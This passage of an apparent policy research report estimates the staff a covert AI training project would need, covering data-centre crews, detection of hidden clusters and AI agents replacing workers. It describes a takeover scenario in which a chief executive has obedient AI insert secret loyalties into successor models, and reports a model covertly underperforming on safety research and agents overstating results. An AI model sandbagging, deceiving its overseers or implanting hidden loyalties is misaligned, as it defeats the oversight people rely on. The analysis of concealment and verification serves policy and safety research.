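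GPT-4o shows that a small group can carry out the training run for a model near the frontier of its day. Thompson placed it level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus or slightly below. But the group drew on the research programme for GPT-4.5, which took hundreds of people, so counting only those who carried out the run leaves out most of the work behind it. The 13 people at Arcee also relied on other people's research, but they could read it in published papers. OpenAI's research was not public, so an outside team of the same size would have had nothing equivalent to draw on.

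The development of GPT-4.5 shows what its hundreds of staff worked on. Preparation began about two years before release and about a year before the training run, and OpenAI carried out several very large trial runs. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in remarks collected in the notes *GPT-4.5* that the company couldn't have trained the model on the software it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster was big enough, so engineers had to make several work together, and he described the old way of operating as "at the edge of what we could keep up with". Failures that are rare on a small cluster become frequent on a huge one. When staff investigated a set of apparently unrelated crashes, they voted on the most likely cause. The real cause, a fault in a simple addition function in PyTorch, had received the fewest votes, and fixing it stopped all the crashes. A team of ten could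 have found that bug too, but nobody would have been free to do other work in the meantime.

Hundreds of people worked on GPT-4.5 over two years. It was better than GPT-4 but had no clear lead over rival models, partly because other developers had found a cheaper way to get better answers by training models to reason. It also cost between 15 and 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. OpenAI's own paper on the model at first included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which the company deleted within hours, as Fortune (2025) reported.

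Nobody has publicly tested whether a small team could lead if it had as many chips as a large one. Organisations that can afford enough computing power to push the frontier can also afford hundreds of technical staff, so their results don't show how much each contributes. A very able group of 20 with OpenAI's computing power might do better than the table implies, but it would lack the supply of tested ideas that let Arcee skip most of its experiments, and would have to run those experiments itself. There is good evidence that a core of roughly five to fifteen people is enough for Case B, before counting any help from AI coding agents. For Case C, that figure covers at most the people at the centre. They would also need their own research programme or access to somebody else's, which people inside a leading lab already have but a state starting from nothing does not.

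## Staff needed to run the data centre and put the model to use

Arcee rented the cluster it used to train Trinity Large, so other firms' employees replaced failed chips and kept the building cool, not the thirteen Arcee staff who worked on the model every day. Contributor lists also leave these workers out, but a training run stops without them, and a project that owns its chips has to find them itself. Any estimate also has to separate the crews who build a data centre, who can number in the thousands, from the much smaller staff who run it.

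### Building a site and running it

Microsoft's site at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has the best figures, because its first building is finished and the company has published counts as well as projections. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that nearly 10,000 construction workers had contributed to the site over two years and that nearly 550 full-time employees now support it. At the busiest times, more than 3,000 builders were there each day, according to Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*. For secrecy, the total number of builders matters more than the daily peak, because everyone who worked there has seen the site.

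Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the building's computing equipment can draw 369 megawatts (MW) and has the computing power of 446,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing chips. The building therefore has 1.5 permanent staff per MW, or 12 per 10,000 H100-equivalents. Its chips are newer and each does the work of more than two H100s, so the ratio is closer to 30 staff per 10,000 physical chips.

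Staffing is similar in Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. The state legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated that the state's data centres had more than 8,000 full-time operating jobs in the 2023 fiscal year. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* puts their power use at about 5,050 MW, which works out at 1.6 people per MW. A typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers. Roughly half are the company's own managers, engineers and technicians, and the rest are contractors such as electricians, pipefitters and guards.

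Two sites for Stargate, the data-centre programme that serves OpenAI, are expected to employ far fewer people for their size. OpenAI expects 450 permanent on-site jobs and more than 2,500 construction jobs in Saline Township, Michigan. In Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025), the builder reported more than 5,600 construction workers on site every day at Abilene, Texas. Construction Owners, a trade publication, gives about 300 permanent jobs there. The table compares these figures with the sites' capacities from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

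| Site | Permanent staff | Power (MW) | Staff per MW | Staff per 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, all data centres | over 8,000 | 5,050 | 1.6 | – |
| Mount Pleasant, first building | 550 | 369 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Mount Pleasant, two buildings | 800 expected | 737 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Saline Township, when complete | 450 expected | 1,400 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Abilene, when complete | 300 expected | 1,200 | 0.25 | 3 |

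Part of the gap comes from the units, because the Mount Pleasant power figures cover only the computing equipment, while the Stargate ones include cooling and lighting. Part of it is probably real, since a bigger site spreads its managers and guards over more chips. But the Stargate figures are forecasts, and such forecasts change. In January 2025, only 57 jobs were guaranteed at Abilene. Advisor Perspectives (2025) explained that this was a minimum for one part of the programme, and Crusoe already expected more than 100. In Memphis, local TV station WREG reported that Elon Musk's xAI was on course for about 320 permanent jobs in its first phase. The city's chamber of commerce later promised 500, but *Imported talent, local pollution*, from the advocacy newsletter Oligarch Watch, could identify only 99 people from public profiles. That is a minimum, since technicians and guards often have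 no such profile. The Microsoft count deserves the most weight, and one to one and a half people per MW is a reasonable rate for a site that is already running.

### Covering a post round the clock

Ratios like these fail at small sites, where staffing depends more on the hours to be covered than on the number of chips. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, sickness and training keep each person away for eight weeks of the year, the post needs 4.2 × 52 ÷ 44, or just under five people.

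The trade magazine Mission Critical sets out a rota of ten engineers that keeps two people on every shift. Six work five eight-hour shifts a week, three work four ten-hour shifts, and the tenth covers absences and training. The nine regular engineers work 360 hours a week in total. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 of those hours, and the other 24 are overlap, when engineers on ten-hour shifts help the next crew.

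Two or three people per shift, or 10 to 15 in all, is generous for an ordinary data centre. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, said a site with that many people had one of the larger staffs it had seen. The big AI sites employ many more, but mostly during the day. BizTimes reported an early plan for Mount Pleasant with 460 jobs, 330 on the first shift and 130 on the second.

Round-the-clock cover sets a minimum number of staff, however small the site. At Microsoft's rate, a 3 MW site would need four or five people, but keeping two technicians on every shift takes ten, and staffing a single guard post takes another five. A project could leave the building empty at night and accept slower repairs, but whether that makes sense depends on how often equipment breaks.

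### Why long runs break down, and who responds

Chips and cables break often. The chips in a pre-training run exchange results at every step, so when one chip or cable fails, the others have to wait. Engineers limit the lost work by regularly saving a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, so they can restart the run from there.

If the parts of a cluster fail independently, the average wait for the first failure is a single part's average life divided by the number of parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on how chips communicate, gives the example of a cluster of 100,000 chips whose network links each last five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so the first link fails after about 26 minutes on average.

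Large training runs are interrupted several times a day. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s (a figure repeated in *From Detection to Recovery*, 2026). Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day in total at eight chips per server. At the same rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would stop about three times a day, and one of 2,048 chips, the size DeepSeek and Arcee used, would stop about once every 40 hours.

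Software handles most failures. The job on 32,000 chips still spent 95% to 97% of its time training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, logged 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips, yet kept its effective training time at 97%. That is more than 400 failures a day, which no crew could clear by hand. Weak recovery wastes a lot of training time. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, dealing with failures took up 56% of the training time, according to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).

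People have to deal with the failures that software can't clear. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting the run on the same machines cleared 73% of failures in a study of 256 chips, but only 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance. In the remaining cases the hardware needs a reset, a repair or a replacement. Technicians on site can swap a part, but some failures have to go to the manufacturer, which brings in outside staff even at a site that the project owns. According to *ReviveMoE*, 2% to 5% of IBM's hardware failed each month, and IBM had to send many of the cases to the manufacturer.

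Some faults also need an expert to diagnose them. In the job on 32,000 chips, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, where the calculation goes wrong without any machine visibly failing. Staff traced them to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. New chips make this worse. *SIGMA* (2025), on training with recently released hardware, reports that diagnosis often requires experts to go through logs by hand. People who can do this usually belong to the core team. They would inevitably know that a large model is in training, because they have to check the model's progress to diagnose these faults.

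Night cover is worth the money for most projects. Leaving 2,048 chips idle for eight hours would cost about $33,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. JLARC found that data-centre workers in Virginia earn about $100,000 a year on average, so ten technicians would cost about $19,000 a week. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one lost night every twelve days. Training engineers can be on call from home, and a core team of a dozen can share that duty without hiring anyone.

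### Building, taking over or renting

The number of people involved depends most on where the chips come from. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assumes in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* that building a new site takes about five person-years of skilled work per MW of data centre and another six per MW of new power generation. The next table applies those rates to three sizes of site. For permanent staff, it uses the range of 0.25 to 1.5 per MW found at the sites above.

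| Size of site | Person-years to build it | Person-years to build its power supply | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW, about 10,000 H100-equivalents | 50 | 60 | 10 to 15, set by shift cover |
| 100 MW, about 100,000 H100-equivalents | 500 | 600 | 25 to 150 |
| 7,400 MW, Epoch AI's American national project | 37,000 | 44,000 | 1,900 to 11,000 |

Person-years understate the number of people involved. CSIS's rate gives about 1,850 person-years for Microsoft's first building, but nearly 10,000 people worked on it. The rate may also be too low for AI sites. Microsoft (2025) projected 12.1 million hours of construction work for its Wisconsin data centres, or about 6,000 person-years, although that covers more than one building. In the national project, building the data centres and power plants would take about 81,000 person-years in total, which is close to the size of the Manhattan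 Project's workforce. Epoch AI notes that the project could use gas plants that utilities already plan to build, which would remove much of the power plant construction from that total.

Nearly all of these people would be unaware of the secret project. An electrician would know where the data centre is and roughly how big it is, but would have no reason to know what the chips will compute. The same is true of the power company, the equipment suppliers and the local officials who approve the plans. The few managers who choose the site and sign for the chips would know more. What the rest know would still help an inspector, whose first task is to find the building.

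A project that takes over chips in its host's existing data centre needs almost no extra staff. Technicians, electricians and guards carry on with their usual work, and they would learn little from seeing the project's chips in use, because the other chips in the building are busy too. The staff who allocate computing time and approve budgets are best placed to notice something, because using thousands of chips for weeks leaves less computing time for others.

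JLARC explains that in one form of renting, called colocation, the landlord supplies power, cooling and guards, often to 20 or more tenants, and each tenant sends its own staff to look after its machines. In a cloud rental, like Arcee's or that of the Soofi S team, the provider's employees look after the chips as well. These employees would be unwitting, but their company knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. Renting therefore saves the most staff but also creates the best record outside the project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that two would require providers to check who their customers are.

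### How large an undeclared cluster could be

In a paper published in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory concluded that, as dangerous models came to need fewer chips, the first part of an agreement to fail would be the search for undeclared sites. Governments can track new chips because only a few companies make them, and inspectors can watch a site they know about, but a hidden site becomes harder to tell from an ordinary building as it shrinks.

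Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster by subtracting the chips with known owners from the total produced. Chipmakers had produced about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be much larger than that. This limit is generous because reaching it would require every untraced chip to be in one place.

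Physical detection gives a much lower figure, because satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The main giveaway is their cooling equipment. This threshold comes from one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres from above. The software found every site over 10 MW in the sample and missed four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study shows detection at this level is possible but does not establish its limit, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

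The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if their operators actively conceal them, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They say the evidence on concealment is thin.

Even the bottom of the range is enough for a lot of catch-up training. Epoch AI estimated that 27 million H100s running for 100 days could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, so 10,000 of them could perform about 10²⁶ in the same time, around five times as many as went into GPT-4. A cluster of that size could repeat a training run as large as GPT-4's in about three weeks. It would have about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. At the staffing rates above, 10 to 15 people could keep it running.

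In case C, anyone pushing the frontier at the scale of the largest data centres would have to work in a visible building and could hide only what happens inside. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, which has the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. That is about eight times the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out. The national project would need 27 times their ceiling of a million chips. The limit on what can be trained in secret rises every year, however, because better algorithms let the same chips train stronger models.

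Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces. Five of the eight proposals they compare would protect whistleblowers, partly for that reason.

### Putting the model to use

Inference engineers load the trained model onto chips and keep it running. Hardware also fails at this stage, a problem that *ReviveMoE* addresses for large mixture-of-experts models. Security staff control access to the model and guard its weights (the learned parameters), since anyone with a copy could run it elsewhere. Evaluators test whether the model meets the project's goals, and someone has to help users.

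Few headcounts for this work have been published. Among the developers discussed earlier, Lialikova and colleagues credited three of their 36 people with work on inference infrastructure. The illustration below therefore uses assumed numbers.

If 30 people inside an organisation used the model during working hours, six staff would be enough to support them. These would be two inference engineers, so that one could be away, a security engineer, two evaluators and one person to help the users. Repairs could wait until morning if the service failed at night. Members of the core team could fill several of these posts, because the engineers who wrote the training software know the model best.

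A public service has to deal with problems at any hour. If it kept ten posts staffed around the clock (two for inference, one for security, two for reports of misuse and five for customer support), it would need 50 people at five per post, before counting anyone who handles sales, billing or legal complaints. DeepSeek listed 126 people under business and compliance in September 2026, which gives some idea of how many more a public service might need. A service for 30 insiders might therefore need about a tenth as many people as even a modest public one.

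Some covert projects would have few users but run a lot of inference, for instance if each user directed hundreds of copies of the model. Such projects need more chips, more technicians and more demanding engineering, but still no customer support. Their staff grows with the size of the cluster and hardly at all with the number of users.

Deployment also adds people who know the secret. A technician can keep chips running without learning what they compute, but an evaluator needs some idea of the model's purpose to test whether it is suitable. The users know the most, because they see every day what the model is for. In the example above, the 30 users outnumber the six staff, and they may well outnumber the core team that trained the model. An estimate that stops at the end of training could therefore miss the largest group of people who know the secret.

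Case A, in which a few insiders alter a lab's model, is the exception because it needs no extra deployment staff. The lab's own staff serve the model to the public without knowing about the alteration. The insiders may need only someone who knows how to use what they built in.

### Whether a strong model needs many customers

A model that only 30 people use might fall behind, because developers learn from what customers ask, where the model fails and which answers people prefer. If the strongest models need data from millions of users, a small internal service would not be enough, and a covert project would have to serve an up-to-date model to the public. It would then need the larger staff, and its model would no longer be a secret.

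*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal essay, gives this as one reason to doubt that an AI company could hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that their abilities grow extremely fast. The essay calls the objection reasonable but not decisive, and its other arguments suggest several replies. It does not measure how much customer data adds.

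One argument for doing without public users is that the model's most valuable early use would be inside the company. If its main job is AI research, the feedback that matters comes from the company's own researchers, and millions of everyday requests from the public would teach it little about that job. This argument is persuasive for research and coding, where developers can often check answers automatically. It is less persuasive for a model meant to persuade or advise the public, which would need to interact with a wide range of people.

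A company could also continue selling weaker models while keeping its best one to itself. The essay suggests this as a source of income, but the weaker models would also supply data. An established lab could do this easily because it already has customers. A state starting from nothing would have to get such data elsewhere.

The essay also suggests giving a few partner industries, such as quantitative finance, limited access to the strongest model. This would bring in demanding users and money, but every partner firm would learn that the model exists. That makes it a poor fit for a project trying to keep the model itself secret, not just its full abilities.

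The objection is weak for catch-up training. Arcee had never served a large general-purpose model to the public when it trained Trinity Large, and part of its post-training data came from stronger models. Other companies' customers had already used those models, so Arcee benefited indirectly from data it never collected. A Case C project has no stronger model to supply training data, so the objection is serious there.

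A small group of users would also find fewer of the model's faults. If 30 people each sent it 50 requests a day, they would send 150,000 in 100 days. They would notice common faults quickly, but would probably not encounter one that appears once in a million requests. Evaluators can search for rare faults deliberately, which is one reason to employ more of them than the number of users alone would justify.

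A company that sells weaker models while secretly running its best one internally may have far more inference capacity than its public products could use. According to the essay, outsiders could look for this excess capacity, but it would probably be very hard to detect because they would need to know how much computing power each public model takes and how heavily people use it.

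## How far AI systems can stand in for staff

All these counts assume that people do the work. As of late 2026, staff at the leading AI companies hand much of it to agents, which are AI systems that can write code, run it and correct their mistakes over many steps. Agents were weaker when Arcee trained Trinity Large, so a team starting now might manage with fewer than thirteen people. In a covert project, each agent may also replace someone who could have objected.

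### The argument that AI removes the need for accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI workers loyal to one person, they argue, would end this dependence. In one of their examples, the chief executive of an AI company has replaced employees with obedient AI systems and orders those systems to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor, and eventually a compromised model reaches the armed forces. This is a Case A project in which the chief executive is the only person who knows about the plan.

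The example depends on AI systems that are at least as good as top human experts at building AI, since nobody is left to correct them. The systems must also obey an order that many employees would refuse. The company must have replaced the people who review code and test models, because a human reviewer could still notice what the AI workforce had done. Davidson and his colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the abilities they had in mind were far beyond those of AI systems at the time. They also expected the number of copies to matter, and estimated that a company could afford to run millions or billions by 2030 if each needed no more computation than a human brain.

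A project that only aims to train a model with a small staff needs much less from its AI agents. They could be poor researchers, provided they took over enough routine engineering for a few people to do the work of a dozen.

### What agents can do in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has some of the most detailed figures from inside a lab. OpenAI estimated how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without human help. The table shows the main results, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

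| Work given to agents | Period | Finished without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | August to mid-October | 25% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the rise could come from better choices of task. The rates also leave out the work researchers kept for themselves, which presumably includes the hardest problems. A 46% success rate on delegated tasks therefore doesn't mean agents do 46% of the research.

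OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Taken literally, that makes six people with agents worth ten without, but the question was hypothetical and people judge these effects badly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that people in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

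METR has also produced the best outside evidence on how much agents speed up a whole lab. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The central estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

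The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI roughly doubled its rate of progress in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and nobody credited agents for the speedup because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later, in which case agents account for much less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

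Converting a speedup into a staff reduction requires an assumption about how pace depends on headcount. If AI explains 80% of the extra pace, it makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. If pace rises in proportion to headcount, a team with agents could keep its old pace with about 58% of its people. Extra staff usually add less than that, since they need coordinating and compete for the same chips. If pace rises only with the square root of headcount, a 1.7-fold speedup is about the same as tripling the staff, so a third of the people could keep the old pace. METR's central figure is therefore consistent with cutting staff by anywhere from two-fifths to two-thirds, and nostalgebraist's explanation would make the cut smaller.

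Agents still do poorly at research from start to finish, which these averages don't show. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to match a training method that lets a model learn from its earlier mistakes. The method came from a recent paper the agents' models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results, so a small team relying on them would need someone able to spot this. The test covers only one discovery, but other evidence agrees. In a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. An account of the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, identifies lack of creativity and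 judgement as the current limits. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Agents do far better when the goal is precise. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude converted Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig code had about 535,000 lines, so the project converted nearly 50,000 lines a day. No one could read that much, so the engineer must have relied mostly on automatic checks. These checks suit a rewrite unusually well because they can compare the new program's behavior with the old one's. Catch-up training has some of the same advantage, since a team repeating known work can compare its results with published ones.

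### Which jobs shrink first

In general, agents take over a job sooner when mistakes are quick and easy to detect. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be automated before the generation of ideas, and that is roughly what has happened. In September 2026, an earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted its agents' work into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of that work, and also more technical help and monitoring of runs. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

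With AI agents monitoring a training run, a project could have fewer engineers watching it at night, but somebody would still have to respond when an agent reported a fault it could not fix. Arcee's monitor could raise an alarm when training stalled, but a person then had to find out why. An agent can read the logs and look for the cause itself. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes Anthropic engineers who assign one copy of Claude to each component of a software system to look through charts and logs for anything strange.

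The jobs that remain are largely choosing and judging. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, but this probably understates their part in planning, because a plan takes few words. This division of work may not last. In the November interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pre-training insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

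Agents succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved inference and serving code, so a project that deployed its model would still need inference engineers. Software agents can't replace a failed chip, so a site drawing 10 MW would still need its 10 to 15 technicians. Someone also has to sign contracts, approve spending and answer the host organisation's questions.

For these reasons, agents reduce the staff needed for Case B more than for Case C, where the team is looking for methods that nobody has tried and has no reference results to check against. Case A gains least from extra labour, because the alteration takes few people and the main obstacle, code review and model testing by the host's own staff, remains however many agents the insiders use.

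### Why supervision sets a floor

A team can still need most of its people after AI agents take over half its tasks. Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week and together complete 100 tasks, of which 50 take two hours each and 50 take six. If agents take over all the two-hour tasks, they remove 100 of the team's 400 hours of work. But somebody still has to describe each of those tasks, check the result and step in when the agent gets stuck. If that takes a quarter of the time the task would have taken by hand, it adds back 25 hours. The team then needs 325 hours a week, or about eight people.

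| What agents do | Hours of hands-on work | Hours of supervision | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 0 | 10 |
| The 50 short tasks | 300 | 25 | 8.1 |
| The 50 short tasks and 40 of the long ones | 60 | 85 | 3.6 |
| All 100 tasks | 0 | 100 | 2.5 |

In general:

people needed = original staff × (1 − s + s × v)

Here s is the share of working hours that agents take over, and v is the time people spend supervising the agents, as a share of the time people would have needed to do the agents' work themselves. When agents do everything, s is 1 and the formula reduces to the original staff multiplied by v, which is the supervision floor. In the third row of the table, where agents do 90 of the 100 tasks, people already spend more time supervising than doing the remaining tasks.

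The quarter is an assumption, since no lab has published how long supervision takes, but the evidence suggests that it is not close to zero. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for 5.7 eight-hour days for each day that a researcher worked. If every hour of running replaced an hour of human work, and researchers did nothing but supervise, v would be about 18%. But an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful, so the true figure may well be higher.

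Poor checking also creates more work later. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that quality problems accumulated as coding agents kept extending their own programs. The models it tested are now several generations old, but the pattern would matter a great deal to a project whose few engineers, ten months in, had to repair training software that none of them had written or read closely.

People also become the bottleneck for the work that agents speed up. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a large speed-up in coding can produce a much smaller one overall when other work holds it back, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. OpenAI's charts fit his view. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) pointed out that code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Experiments need chips as well as code, so a shortage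 of chips may be part of the reason. Checking is another constraint. Scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and heavy demand for verifying what AI systems produce.

The minimum number of people needed is likely to fall as agents become more reliable, though perhaps more slowly than benchmark scores imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside companies with the length predicted from benchmark scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year.

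Even if the arithmetic allows a team of two and a half people, that team would have to understand data, training software, post-training and evaluation well enough to tell when an agent was wrong. Two or three people can cover that range only if each is unusually versatile.

Agents also cost money. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Ten people working at the median rate for 200 days would spend $4.8 million, close to the cost of V3's final training run. A project that rented agents would also send its code through another company's computers. A project that ran its own agents would need a strong model before it started and would have to use some of its chips to run it.

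### Agents that refuse, or quietly do worse

The accomplice argument depends on AI workers obeying, but developers train models to refuse some orders. Davidson and his colleagues recommended that developers adopt rules under which AI systems that do AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get round security. One of their scenarios shows how such a rule could fail. Managers argue that stricter ethical limits would harm productivity, so the company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, and the systems then comply with unethical but legal requests.

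Anthropic goes further than a test of legality. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts have traditionally needed. If a covert project replaced staff with such a model, the model could refuse to help, as some of those staff might have.

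This protection has two large gaps. First, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a model built for a special purpose could follow different rules. Second, much of the work in a covert project looks like ordinary engineering. An agent repairing a script that loads data would have little reason to suspect the project's purpose. A refusal is most likely when the task itself reveals the purpose, as the central task in Case A would. Most tasks in Case B would be the same as in any legitimate training run.

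Models can also resist without refusing. In November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse on some safety research than on comparable work and had not disclosed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the research, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. OpenAI wrote that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The finding shows that an AI workforce can be less than fully obedient without its owners noticing, but it doesn't show what would happen in a covert project, because these were legitimate tasks at the company that built the model.

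For a small team, hidden underperformance could be worse than a refusal. A refusal is obvious, so the team can give the task to a person. Poor work that looks like honest effort can send a project in the wrong direction for weeks, and three people supervising dozens of agents have little time to find out why an experiment failed. They would have to check more of the output, which would raise v and therefore the supervision floor. But hidden underperformance alerts nobody outside the project, whereas a human objector can go to a regulator or a journalist. Refusals and underperformance by AI therefore make a covert project slower and less reliable but do little to expose it, unless the project rents its agents, in which case the provider may notice the refused requests.

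Someone who controls a model's weights could, in principle, retrain it until it complied, but a customer who rents access could not. Insiders at a lab would have to get past its controls, and Forethought recommends making those strong enough to stop even senior executives from obtaining a model without safeguards. Anyone can download the weights of openly released models, but these models tend to trail the best closed ones, as V4 did, so relying on one would save less labour.

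Retraining also needs people skilled in post-training and a reliable way to tell whether it has worked. A reliable check may be harder to get than skilled people. OpenAI had full access to GPT-6 Astra and a large research staff, and still did not find the exact cause of the drop. A small team might stop open refusals without knowing whether quieter ones remained. The people doing the retraining would also have to know which requests the model had refused, so it would be hard to hide the project's purpose from them.

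## Working out the estimate for three kinds of project

The evidence so far gives separate figures for the core team, the data centre and the work that AI agents can take over. To combine them into one estimate, we need a list of the jobs that somebody has to do and a rule for converting those jobs into a headcount.

### The formula

A project that trains and runs its own model has ten functions to fill: model design and pre-training, data, post-training, training software, evaluation, inference, hardware, the facility, security and management. For each one:

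people = posts × shift cover × back-up cover × (1 − s + s × v)

Posts are the jobs that must be filled at any one time. Shift cover is 1 for a post staffed in office hours and 5 for one staffed round the clock, as worked out for data centres. Back-up cover allows for illness and resignations, and a value of 1.25 means one spare person for every four posts. The term in brackets is the earlier reduction for AI agents, where s is the share of hours they take over and v accounts for the work of supervising them. The project total is the sum over all functions.

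Suppose training software needs three posts staffed in office hours, with one spare person for every four. Agents take over two-fifths of the work, but supervising them takes a quarter of the time this saves. Training software then needs 3 × 1 × 1.25 × 0.7, or 2.6 people. Keeping one hardware technician on duty at all hours takes 1 × 5 × 1 × 1, or five people. That post needs no extra back-up, because the factor of five already allows for holidays and sickness.

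Rounding only the final sum is better, because one person can fill parts of several jobs. Such overlap is common in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which has the fullest public list of staff by function. The 24 people it credits with monitoring the training run include all 14 credited with the software for distributed training and all eight credited with checking that the hardware calculated correctly.

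### Case B, function by function

Catch-up training comes first because it has the best evidence. The table assumes about 10,000 chips in an existing data centre.

| Function | Posts (low / middle / high) | People (low / middle / high) | Rests on | Know the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and pre-training | 2 / 4 / 5 | 1 / 4.3 / 7.5 | Judgement | Yes |
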